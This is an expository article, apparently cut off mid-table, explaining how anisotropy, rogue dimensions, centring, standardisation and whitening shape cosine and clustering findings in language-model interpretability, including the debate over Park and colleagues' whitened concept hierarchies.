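# How anisotropy and layerwise intrinsic dimension affect geometric findings in language model interpretability

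## Activations, features and the measures used to compare them

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a language model represents from the numbers it computes between input and output. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. They then measure angles and distances and look for groups of points that lie close together. If the arrows for "Monday" and "Tuesday" point in almost the same direction, researchers take that as evidence that the model treats the two words alike.

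Activation vectors tend to share a large common direction, and a few of their coordinates are far larger than the rest. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the points vary locally, usually rises and then falls from the first layer to the last. Any of these properties can change an angle or a distance without any change in what the model represents. It is therefore unclear how much of the clustering and similarity that researchers report comes from them.

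### From activations to features

An activation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the activation that researchers usually study is that of the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds. In the notation of *MoRFI* (2026), a paper on identifying features, layer ℓ updates the vector h in two steps:

b = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(LayerNorm(h(ℓ−1)))

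h(ℓ) = b + MLP(LayerNorm(b))

Attention brings in information from other tokens, the MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and LayerNorm rescales the input to both. Attention and the MLP change a token's vector only by adding to it, so a large constant vector added by an early layer stays there until a later layer adds its opposite.

After the last layer, the model normalises the activation once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalised activation with a token's row is the token's score for coming next. Moving the activation towards the row for "cold" makes "cold" more likely to come next.

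A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states the working assumption that an activation is approximately a sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ plus noise, where each w is a concept's direction and most of the x's are zero for any given token. The model can have more of these directions than its activations have coordinates. Researchers usually call this assumption the Linear Representation Hypothesis, as *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) does. The standard tool for finding features returns directions whether or not the hypothesis holds.

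That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write its two halves in a form close to this:

z = σ(xE + e)

x̂ = zD + b

The encoder matrix E and bias e turn an activation x into a long list z of feature values, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder matrix D and bias b turn z into an approximation x̂ of x. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping z sparse, either by penalizing active features or by keeping only the k largest values. Row i of D is the decoder vector of feature i. The SAE multiplies this row by the feature's value zᵢ and adds the result to x̂.

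Most geometric work identifies a feature with its decoder vector alone. Liu and Deng prefer to pair that vector with the matching column of E, because the column determines when the feature activates. The SAE also adds the bias b to every reconstruction, regardless of which features are active, so b can represent a mean shared by all activations, and the decoder vectors don't have to include it.

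### Similarity, distance and spread

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites, and it does not depend on their lengths. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits it into a sum of contributions, one from each coordinate. These contributions can be very unequal. Suppose two vectors have 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 are random numbers of size about 1, unrelated between the vectors, and one equals 100 in both. The squared length of each vector is about 10,999, and the large coordinate supplies 10,000 of it. The cosine similarity is about 0.91, even though the other 999 coordinates are unrelated.

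Timkey and van Schijndel found such coordinates in several models and call them rogue dimensions. They also point out that a large mean and a large variance distort cosine similarity in different ways. A coordinate that is large but nearly constant raises every cosine, while the differences between pairs still come from the rest of the vector. If the coordinate averages zero but varies widely from token to token, the average cosine can stay low, yet that coordinate alone may determine which pairs look similar.

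The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the length of their difference, ‖u − v‖. For vectors of length 1, its square equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so distance and cosine rank pairs by closeness in the same order. Quigley (2026) uses this fact in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* to justify rescaling vectors before measuring distances. On raw vectors of unequal length, the two measures can rank pairs very differently.

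A cloud of points has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix C. The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of C are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, and the eigenvalues λ are the variances along those axes. A long thin cloud has one large eigenvalue and many small ones.

The participation ratio condenses the eigenvalues into an effective number of linear directions:

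PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the participation ratio as a soft count. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but increases the matrix's rank by one. Small samples bias the ratio downwards. By their approximation, a cloud with a true ratio of 100 gives a value of about 50 from a sample of 100 vectors. Recording only some of the coordinates can lower the estimate further.

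### A line that fills three dimensions

The participation ratio counts straight directions, so it can exceed the intrinsic dimension (ID) of curved data. ID is the number of independent directions needed to describe the points locally. For example, the points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t) form a closed curve that rises and dips twice as the angle t runs once round the circle. The curve's ID is 1 because t alone is enough to locate any point on it. But the three coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance ½, so the eigenvalues are all ½ and the participation ratio is 3, the highest value possible in three dimensions. Replacing the third coordinate with 0 flattens the curve into a circle and lowers the ratio to 2, while the ID stays at 1.

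In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) use a flat ring and a warped ring to make the same point about brain recordings. They call the linear quantity "embedding dimension". In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to language models. They define the linear dimension as the number of dimensions in the smallest flat subspace that accounts for nearly all the variance.

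On real data, the ID also depends on the scale at which it is measured. Estimators usually use distances between near neighbours. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) warn that noise hides the true dimension in very small neighbourhoods (a slightly fuzzy ring looks solid under enough magnification), and that curvature distorts the estimate in very large ones. They look for a range of scales over which the estimate stays roughly constant.

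### Centring, standardisation and whitening

Three corrections recur in this literature:

- Centring subtracts the mean vector: x − μ.
- Standardisation centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation: (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.
- Whitening applies a matrix W that leaves every direction with variance 1 and no correlations: W(x − μ), where WᵀW = C⁻¹.

*Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) explains that infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition on W, and that they differ from one another by a rotation. PCA whitening rotates the data onto its principal axes and divides each axis by its standard deviation. ZCA whitening does the same and then rotates the data back, which keeps the new coordinates as close as possible to the old ones. For centred data, the choice doesn't affect cosines or distances, because rotations preserve both. Kessy and colleagues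 also note that whitening does not strictly require centring, so vectors reported as "whitened" may still have a nonzero mean. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) centres the activations first and adds a small constant to each eigenvalue before taking its square root, because dividing by a standard deviation near zero would greatly amplify directions that contain little besides noise.

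The table uses three vectors in two dimensions, a = (8, 1), b = (10, 0) and c = (12, 2). Their mean is (10, 1), the standard deviations of the coordinates are 2 and 1 (dividing by n − 1), and the correlation between the coordinates is 0.5. For the last row, we project the standardised vectors onto the diagonals y = x and y = −x and divide the resulting coordinates by √1.5 and √0.5 respectively.

| | a | b | c | Cosines ab, ac, bc | Distances ab, ac, bc | PR |
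|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (8, 1) | (10, 0) | (12, 2) | 0.992, 0.999, 0.986 | 2.24, 4.12, 2.83 | 1.32 |
| Centred | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) | (2, 1) | 0, −0.89, −0.45 | 2.24, 4.12, 2.83 | 1.32 |
| Standardised | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 1) | 0, −0.71, −0.71 | 1.41, 2.24, 2.24 | 1.60 |
| Whitened | (−0.58, −1) | (−0.58, 1) | (1.15, 0) | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 |

Among the raw vectors, a and c have the highest cosine similarity and the largest Euclidean distance. Centring makes them point in nearly opposite directions without changing any distances. Standardisation also changes the distances, because it shrinks the first coordinate relative to the second.

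Whitening makes all three pairs equally similar only because the sample is so small. Any three points in a plane that do not lie on one line whiten to an equilateral triangle. Likewise, any d + 1 points in d dimensions become equidistant if they do not all lie in one hyperplane. Fitting a whitening matrix to too few activations therefore erases any groups among them.

### Two meanings of anisotropy

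The word "anisotropy" refers to two different properties of a set of activations. The older usage in this field goes back to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen word occurrences at a given layer. If directions were uniformly distributed, the average would be 0. Ethayarajh interprets an average near 1 to mean that all the vectors occupy a narrow cone.

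Ethayarajh used the average cosine of random pairs as a baseline to subtract from other scores. If random pairs in a layer average 0.99, then occurrences of one word with a mean cosine of 0.95 are less similar than random pairs, even though 0.95 looks high on its own. Subtracting a baseline is a much weaker correction than centring because it lowers every score by the same amount, which preserves the order of the pairs. Centring can reverse that order, as it did for a and c.

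Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argue in *IsoScore* that the mean cosine does not measure isotropy. Mathematically, a distribution is isotropic when its covariance is proportional to the identity matrix, so that its variance is equal in every direction, wherever its mean lies. A small spherical cloud of points far from the origin is isotropic in this sense but has a mean cosine near 1. A long, thin cloud centred on the origin has a mean cosine of 0, because positive and negative cosines cancel, even though nearly all its variance lies in one direction and its participation ratio (PR) is close to 1. The paper's own measure, IsoScore, ranges from 0 for a line to 1 for a ball. Its published formula takes several steps but simplifies to (PR − 1)/(d − 1), where d is the number of coordinates, so IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio.

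Both meanings of anisotropy are still in use, sometimes within the same paper. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) introduces anisotropy as a narrow cone with high pairwise cosines and soon afterwards connects it with concentration along a few dominant directions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) distinguishes the two and computes both mean cosine and IsoScore. It describes mean cosine as a local measure and IsoScore as a global one. The word "local" is a little misleading, because mean cosine is computed on randomly drawn tokens, which are seldom neighbours.

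A shared mean affects some comparisons but not others. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) contrasts nearest neighbours ranked by cosine, which a shared mean can reorder, with correlations computed separately for each neuron across sentences. The shared mean doesn't affect these correlations because the formula subtracts each neuron's mean.

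### Three things called clustering

Clustering token activations treats each occurrence of a token as a point. A cluster is a group of occurrences with similar activations, such as the names of months across many sentences. Li and colleagues instead cluster the differences between activations, looking for groups of parallel differences that might encode a relation such as country to capital.

Researchers who cluster SAE decoder vectors work with one point per feature and need no text once the SAE is trained. They usually compare the vectors by cosine similarity.

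Li and colleagues cluster features by how often they fire together, without using angles. They run documents through a model, count how often two features are active within the same block of 256 tokens, convert the counts into a score such as the phi coefficient (a correlation for yes-or-no variables), and group features with high scores. A feature for opening brackets and one for semicolons could fire together in every file of code even though their decoder vectors are at right angles. Features for "Monday" and "Thursday" might have almost parallel decoder vectors but never be active on the same token.

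Anisotropy therefore affects these clusterings differently. The mean and covariance of the activations directly affect any clustering of token activations. They affect decoder vectors only through what the SAE learned from those activations, and decoder vectors also have their own mean and covariance. The activations' geometry affects groups of co-firing features only by shaping which features the SAE found and when they activate.

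### Candidate explanations of apparent clusters

When an algorithm finds clusters in a model's activations, rogue dimensions can be a simpler explanation than the model sorting its concepts into groups. If a single coordinate is huge on punctuation and small elsewhere, any method that relies on distance will separate punctuation from everything else, whatever the values of the other coordinates. Such clusters should weaken or vanish once the analyst removes or standardises that coordinate.

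The overall covariance could have the same effect even when no single coordinate is responsible. A standard algorithm such as k-means, set to find five groups, will divide even a smooth elongated cloud into five. Quigley argues that a geometric statistic supports a claim of structure only if it differs from its value on a covariance-matched null, which consists of random Gaussian points with the same mean and covariance as the data. However, two real, well-separated groups also stretch a cloud along the line between them, so clusters may themselves have produced the covariance. A statistic that matches its null value therefore does not rule out clusters.

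The last candidate explanation is the rise in intrinsic dimension in the middle layers, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a phase of high dimensionality. As points spread over more independent directions, the distances to near and far neighbours tend to become more similar, which makes groups harder to tell apart. An algorithm might then find clear clusters in the early and late layers but not in the middle, even if the way the model groups concepts never changed. This would mainly explain differences between layers, and is less useful for explaining why a single layer shows clusters at all.

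The candidates partly overlap. A rogue dimension with a large variance is one entry on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so a covariance-matched null already includes it. But such a null does not necessarily preserve intrinsic dimension. For the saddle-shaped ring, the null is a round ball of points with the same mean, covariance and participation ratio of 3, but its intrinsic dimension is 3, while the ring's is 1. Whitening would change only the size of the two shapes.

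## What follows from the mathematics of cosine, centring and whitening alone

Some patterns in cosines and distances appear in any set of vectors with a given mean and covariance, whatever the vectors represent. Simple algebra gives the size of these patterns, and therefore how much of a reported similarity the mean and covariance alone explain.

### A shared mean raises every cosine

Take two activations x and y, drawn independently from a cloud with mean m and covariance S. Each is the mean plus a deviation, x = m + e and y = m + f, so their dot product has four terms:

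x·y = |m|² + m·e + m·f + e·f

The deviations average zero and e is independent of f, so the last three terms average zero, leaving |m|². The squared length of each vector averages |m|² + trace S, where trace S is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. When many coordinates contribute to the variance, lengths differ little from vector to vector, and the average cosine of random pairs is close to a simple ratio:

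average cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + trace S)

Suppose the activations have 768 coordinates, each with variance 1, and one coordinate has a mean of 60 while the others have a mean of zero. Then |m|² is 3,600 and trace S is 768, so the average cosine is about 3,600/4,368, or 0.82. If that coordinate also had a mean of zero, the average cosine would be zero.

The ratio can also be calculated from the average cosine. If random pairs in a layer have an average cosine of 0.99, the squared length of the mean is 99 times the total variance. But the average cosine doesn't show how the mean is spread across coordinates. A mean of about 2.2 in every one of the 768 coordinates also gives an average cosine of 0.82, with no rogue dimension to remove.

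A shared mean squeezes the differences between pairs as well. If all the deviations have the same length and are perpendicular to m, then

raw cosine = c + (1 − c) × centred cosine

where c is the average cosine. With c at 0.82, a centred cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.91 and one of −0.5 becomes 0.74. Every pair then looks similar, though the pairs keep their order. The order can change when deviations have unequal lengths or lie partly along the mean, as they did for the vectors a, b and c earlier.

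### How widely random cosines scatter

Centring brings the average cosine to about zero, but individual pairs still scatter around it. Along the axes of the cloud, x·y is a sum of products xᵢyᵢ. These products are uncorrelated, and each has variance λᵢ², where λᵢ is the eigenvalue for that axis. The average of (x·y)² is therefore the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Dividing by the squared average of |x|² gives

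average squared cosine ≈ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² = 1 / PR

The cosine between two randomly chosen vectors typically has a size of about one over the square root of the participation ratio. This approximation works well for Gaussian data that vary in many directions, because the vectors then have nearly the same length.

When variance is equal across 2,304 directions (the width of the language model Gemma 2 2B), cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.02. With an effective 50 directions, it is 0.14. A cosine of 0.3 is 14 standard deviations from zero in the first case and only about two in the second. Among a million random pairs, the largest cosine would be around 0.1 in the first case and around 0.6 in the second. A fixed threshold for calling two vectors "similar" is therefore easier to pass by chance in layers with lower participation ratios.

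Whitening makes all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix equal, which raises the participation ratio to d, the full number of dimensions. Cosines between random vectors then have the smallest possible spread, about 1/√d, so unrelated vectors look almost perpendicular.

### One coordinate can make two groups

Adding the same vector to every point creates no groups, because it leaves the distances between points unchanged, but a coordinate that switches between two distant values can create them. Suppose the large coordinate in the earlier example is +60 half the time and −60 the other half, and the other 767 coordinates stay as they were. Two vectors with the same sign in that coordinate then have a cosine of about 0.82 and are about 39 apart, while two with opposite signs have a cosine of about −0.82 and are about 126 apart. Any clustering method will find two tight groups, although the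 other 767 coordinates are pure noise.

The mean cosine of random pairs is close to zero, as it is for any long, thin cloud centred on the origin, but the participation ratio is only about 1.5.

Standardisation divides the switching coordinate by 60, turning its values into +1 and −1. The typical distance is then 39.17 within a group and 39.22 between groups, so a method that compares distances can barely tell the groups apart. The groups still exist, and a histogram of that coordinate alone would show two separate spikes. Whether standardisation has removed an artefact or a fact about the model depends on what the coordinate does, which can't be determined from the algebra alone.

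Scores based on explained variance have the same weakness. In an appendix, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) works through invented two-dimensional examples in which a linear formula predicts a vector from two concepts. When the vector carries no information about the second concept, the formula still explains 99.1% of the variance, because most of the variance comes from the first concept. After whitening, the score falls to 56.4%. Whitening makes the two directions count equally, so a formula that predicts only one of them should score about one half.

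### Simplices that any vectors would form

A regular simplex is a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Researchers look for it because of "neural collapse", a late stage in training image classifiers when the class averages settle at the corners of one. If a regular simplex with K corners is centred on the origin, the cosine between any two corners is −1/(K−1). Researchers have therefore taken a mean cosine near that value as evidence that a model's categories form a simplex.

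Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, shows that centring alone produces the value. The proof takes one line. Centred vectors v₁, …, v_K add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero:

(|v₁|² + … + |v_K|²) + (the sum of vⱼ·vₖ over all j ≠ k) = 0

If every vector has length r, the first bracket equals Kr². The second has K(K−1) terms, each equal to r² times a cosine, so the cosines must average exactly −1/(K−1).

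The average cosine reveals little about the shape that vectors form. If two unit vectors point left and two point right, two of the six pairs have cosine 1 and four have cosine −1, so the average is −1/3. A regular tetrahedron has the same average, but these four vectors lie on a line. Abrahao concludes that the identity invalidates a family of published simplex claims, including some from an earlier version of the same work, and recommends checking how much the individual cosines vary, since they are all equal in a true simplex.

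Whitening goes further, because it can make a real regular simplex out of anything. Put n centred points into the rows of a matrix X and whiten them by their own covariance to get a matrix Y. Each column of Y is a list of n numbers that add up to zero, and such lists form a space of n − 1 dimensions. If the points span n − 1 dimensions, Y has n − 1 perpendicular columns, all equally long, and these fill that whole space. The dot products between the whitened points are then

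YYᵀ = (n − 1)(I − J/n)

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. X no longer appears in the result. Every pair of points has cosine −1/(n−1) and distance √(2(n−1)), whatever the points meant and wherever they lay. For three points the distance is 2, as in the last row of the earlier table. The result also holds when the space has more than n − 1 dimensions, provided the whitening works within the subspace that the points occupy.

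Larger samples show the same effect more weakly. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports that when 5,000 Gaussian points in 768 dimensions are whitened by their own covariance, their distances from the origin have a standard deviation of 0.649, whereas whitening by the true covariance would give 0.707. The ratio of these two values is close to √(1 − 768/5,000). As the sample shrinks towards 769 points, the spread falls to zero and the points form a regular simplex. The paper's remedy is to apply the same whitening to random points with a matched covariance.

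### Park and colleagues' whitened vocabulary

These results matter for a well-known claim about how language models represent categories. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the unembedding. They began from a freedom in how one writes the model down. Let γ(y) be the row for token y and λ(x) the final activation for a text x. Choose any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector γ₀, and define

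g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀)

ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x)

The dot product of ℓ(x) and g(y) is λ(x)·γ(y) minus λ(x)·γ₀. The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the model converts scores into probabilities. The model therefore makes the same predictions for every choice of A, but the angles between tokens depend on A, so the predictions cannot determine which angles are the true ones.

Park and colleagues chose A so that concepts a writer can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to, are at right angles. They call the resulting dot product the causal inner product, and they estimate A by whitening the unembedding rows. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes the same step as a choice of metric. Cosine after whitening is the angle between the original vectors under the Mahalanobis metric, which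 counts a difference as large when it is large relative to the variance in its direction:

cosine after whitening = uᵀC⁻¹v / √(uᵀC⁻¹u × vᵀC⁻¹v)

In this space, Park and colleagues define a vector for a concept such as "animal" by its effect. Adding the vector to an activation must make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. It follows that every animal word has the same dot product with the vector, and that the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference "mammal" minus "animal". That difference shifts the odds between mammals and other animals, so if the two were not perpendicular, adding "animal" would shift those odds too. This theorem is about ideal concept vectors and does not show that a real model has any.

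Park, Choe and colleagues looked in Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, for vectors representing 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. They estimated each vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which seeks a direction along which the projections of a concept's words are nearly equal and well away from zero. As the theorem predicts, the cosine between a parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero across the hierarchy. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, an early presentation of the work, also stated that the vectors for the members of a category, such as "mammal", "bird" and "fish", form a simplex.

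### The same geometry from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on material that should not show this geometry. One test used categories of random objects, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" in one and "sandwich", "plank" and "rainbow" in another. These categories also looked perpendicular and formed simplices. The animal categories did the same when the researchers replaced the trained unembedding with a random one. In a third test, words for joy appeared unrelated to the direction for sadness, although one might expect the two to be opposed.

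Their explanation starts with an imaginary model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular. (If the vectors are also centred, they form a regular simplex instead, which for a large vocabulary is almost the same thing.) Take six tokens, a to f, and call the first three "bleggs" and the other three "rubes". Among the bleggs, call a a "lant". With perpendicular token vectors of length 1, the concept vectors are simply the averages of their members:

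blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)

lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of the first and last lines is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The made-up hierarchy satisfies the theorem exactly, as would any other consistent hierarchy over these tokens.

Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular to one another. Golechha and colleagues argue that the vectors are still nearly perpendicular, since random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of about 1/√2,048, or 0.02. Their objection to the simplices is that any k points form a simplex of some shape unless one of them lies in the flat space through the others, which practically never happens with random points in 2,048 dimensions. This objection seems to me essentially decisive against a claim about shape, because no set of categories could have failed the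 test.

In the comments under an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a reader reported repeating the exercise with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random tokens also formed simplices, but smaller ones than the animals did. Any evidence of meaning is therefore in the size of the simplex.

### The authors' reply

Kiho Park objected in the same comments that the emotion plot never estimated a vector for joy. When that vector was estimated from the critics' word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. This positive similarity fits the theory's prediction that sibling concepts share their parent's component.

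Park also agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and pointed to a second version that adds them. One baseline replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference then moves far from zero, and Park takes this to show that high dimensionality does not explain the result. But this baseline cannot separate meaningful hierarchies from made-up ones, because unrelated vectors also give a cosine far from zero. If p and c are unrelated vectors of equal length, the −p term in c − p makes its cosine with p equal to −1/√2, or about −0.71.

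Shuffling is a better control. Park and colleagues reassigned the unembedding rows to tokens at random, which keeps the nesting of the word lists but destroys their meaning. Parents and differences stayed perpendicular. An appendix gives the reason, which is the blegg calculation in general form. If a child has N words, its parent has M, and all the word vectors are perpendicular with squared length d, then the average vectors satisfy

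child·parent = d/M = parent·parent

so (child − parent)·parent is zero. Nested lists are enough to produce the result, and the original finding was therefore no evidence that the model represents hierarchy.

They then broke the nesting by estimating every vector from its own random 70% of the words. The same arithmetic predicts a cosine of about −0.24 for shuffled words when the child is half the size of its parent, and the shuffled data moved to around −0.2. With the real words the cosine stayed near zero, so shuffled words do not reproduce this result. Real animal words share a component, so two different samples of them have nearly the same average. Consistent with this, a related test found that words left out of the estimate project onto their concept's vector at close to the predicted value, and at close to zero after shuffling.

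This shows that words of one category share a direction in the whitened vocabulary, which is a narrower claim than the theorem. It is weaker evidence that each child's difference from its parent is perpendicular to the parent, because part of that is automatic too. When each of the parent's words belongs to exactly one child, the parent's average is the weighted average of the children's averages. The weighted average of the differences is therefore zero for any data, and so is the weighted average of their dot products with the parent. The paper's estimator is close to an average but not identical to one. Park and colleagues also found that the cosines move away from zero if they centre the unembedding without whitening it. They present this as support for the causal inner product, but cosines between random vectors vary more widely without whitening anyway.

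The critics acknowledged that the new controls were much better. They still worried about steering (adding a concept's vector to change what a model writes) if the vectors for opposites such as joy and sadness do not point in opposite directions.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

If the shared directions are real, they still need an explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive them from how often words appear near each other. They start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector. These vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries compare how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. In real text, the entries fall roughly exponentially with the distance between the two words in WordNet. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through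 "animal", and occur together more often than "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart.

The proof uses the symmetry of a tree in which every branch splits in two. If co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree, swapping the two halves below any split leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged. Its eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that some vary only with depth and others take opposite signs on the two sides of one split. Eigenvectors for higher splits have larger eigenvalues. In a tree of organisms, the first eigenvector is nearly constant, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

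Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding, in both cases well above a baseline with shuffled labels. The unembedding result held with and without whitening, so the choice of metric did not create it. They also repeated Park and colleagues' test, with the 70% samples, on vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. Parents and child-minus-parent differences were again nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular, even without noise.

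This affects how the geometry should be interpreted more than whether it exists. A model that had learned only which words occur together would pass the test, so passing it is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchy. The theory covers only word2vec-style vectors, leaves out ambiguous words, and does not explain how training a transformer leads to the same arrangement.

### Whitened alignment across languages

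The causal inner product should also be useful if its directions carry meaning. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this by transferring concept directions between languages. They whitened a concept direction from the source language by the covariance of that language's unembedding rows, rotated it to fit the target language, and undid the whitening with the target's covariance. They then measured the cosine between the result and the direction for the same concept found directly in the target language. Their baseline used the rotation alone.

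Across 17 models and four language pairs, the whitened version beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, which is about chance. The researchers also tested fake covariance matrices that kept the real eigenvalues but had random eigenvectors. These won 51.0% of the time, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.95), so the real eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance made no measurable contribution. Whitening hardly helped in either form, so the experiment failed to show a benefit. It does not directly refute the theory, because the theory concerns the unembedding and the directions tested here came from activations.

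Whitening helps in some uses. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a hierarchical SAE trained on an unembedding matrix learned coherent features only when the matrix was whitened first. That judgement is based on inspecting examples, and better features would not show that the model uses the whitened angles.

Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions in the activations lie mostly where the unembedding has little variance. On average, the top-variance directions must cover 92.6% of the unembedding's variance before they contain half of a concept vector's squared length, compared with 75.8% for a random vector. The pattern held for differences between averages, SAE decoder vectors and linear classifiers, although in one model, Llama 3.2 3B, the gap on this measure was almost nil. Differences between unembedding rows, by contrast,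 lay mostly in high-variance directions. Whitening by the unembedding covariance therefore enlarges the directions that hold concepts in the activations and shrinks those that distinguish words in the vocabulary.

### What each correction discards

Centring subtracts the sample mean from every activation and leaves the distances between activations unchanged. The mean depends on what the sample contains. Suppose nine tenths of the tokens are English and one tenth French, and the averages of the two languages differ by a vector D. The overall mean lies a tenth of the way from the English average to the French one. After centring, English activations keep an average offset of size 0.1D and French ones an average offset of size 0.9D, so the squared offset is 81 times larger for French. Random pairs of French activations can therefore still have high cosines, even though the data as a whole is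 centred.

Standardisation also discards the relative sizes of the coordinates, but it can only correct variation that lines up with individual coordinates. If the switch between +60 and −60 ran along the diagonal, it would add or subtract about 2.2 in every coordinate. Standardisation would then divide every coordinate by the same number, so the cosines would stay at 0.82 within each group and −0.82 between the two groups.

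Whitening removes all differences in variance and all correlations, including those that real groups create. After whitening, the averages of two equally common groups are at most 2 apart, however far apart they were before, while two random points in 768 dimensions are typically about 39 apart. If there are K tight, equally common groups whose averages span K − 1 dimensions, whitening places every pair of groups about √(2K) apart. Such groups for birds, fish and rocks would become equally distant, even if birds had been closer to fish than to rocks.

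Whitening can also greatly amplify weak, noisy directions. If the largest eigenvalue is 160,000 times the smallest, roughly the condition number Acharya and colleagues list for Gemma 2, whitening amplifies the weakest direction 400-fold relative to the strongest.

How whitening affects the mean depends on the matrix used. Whitening with the covariance but without centring leaves the average cosine in the first example at 0.82, because the covariance there is already the identity. Some papers, including *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, instead use the average of hhᵀ over uncentred activations h. This treats the mean as another direction of spread, so the average cosine falls to about 1/768.

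None of these maps destroys information, since anyone who keeps the mean and the matrix can reverse them. A linear classifier that separates two groups before whitening has an exact counterpart afterwards. As *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) points out, whitening equalises the mean and covariance but not the third and higher moments, which describe features such as lopsidedness and multiple peaks. Clusters can survive in these higher moments even when average distances no longer show them.

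## Measurements of single dimensions: how few of them drive cosine similarity

The algebra shows how one oversized coordinate would affect cosine similarity. To find out whether real models have such coordinates, Timkey and van Schijndel examined the language models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet in 2021. Each has 12 layers and activations with 768 coordinates. The researchers ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia through each model and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. For comparison, they used two older word-embedding methods, Word2Vec and GloVe.

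### Each coordinate's share of the average cosine

Coordinate i adds uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) to the cosine of two activations u and v. Averaging this term over all pairs gives the coordinate's contribution to the layer's mean cosine. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of that mean. The table gives the shares that Timkey and van Schijndel measured in some of the most anisotropic layers.

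| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share of largest coordinate | Share of largest three | r² after removing the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 |
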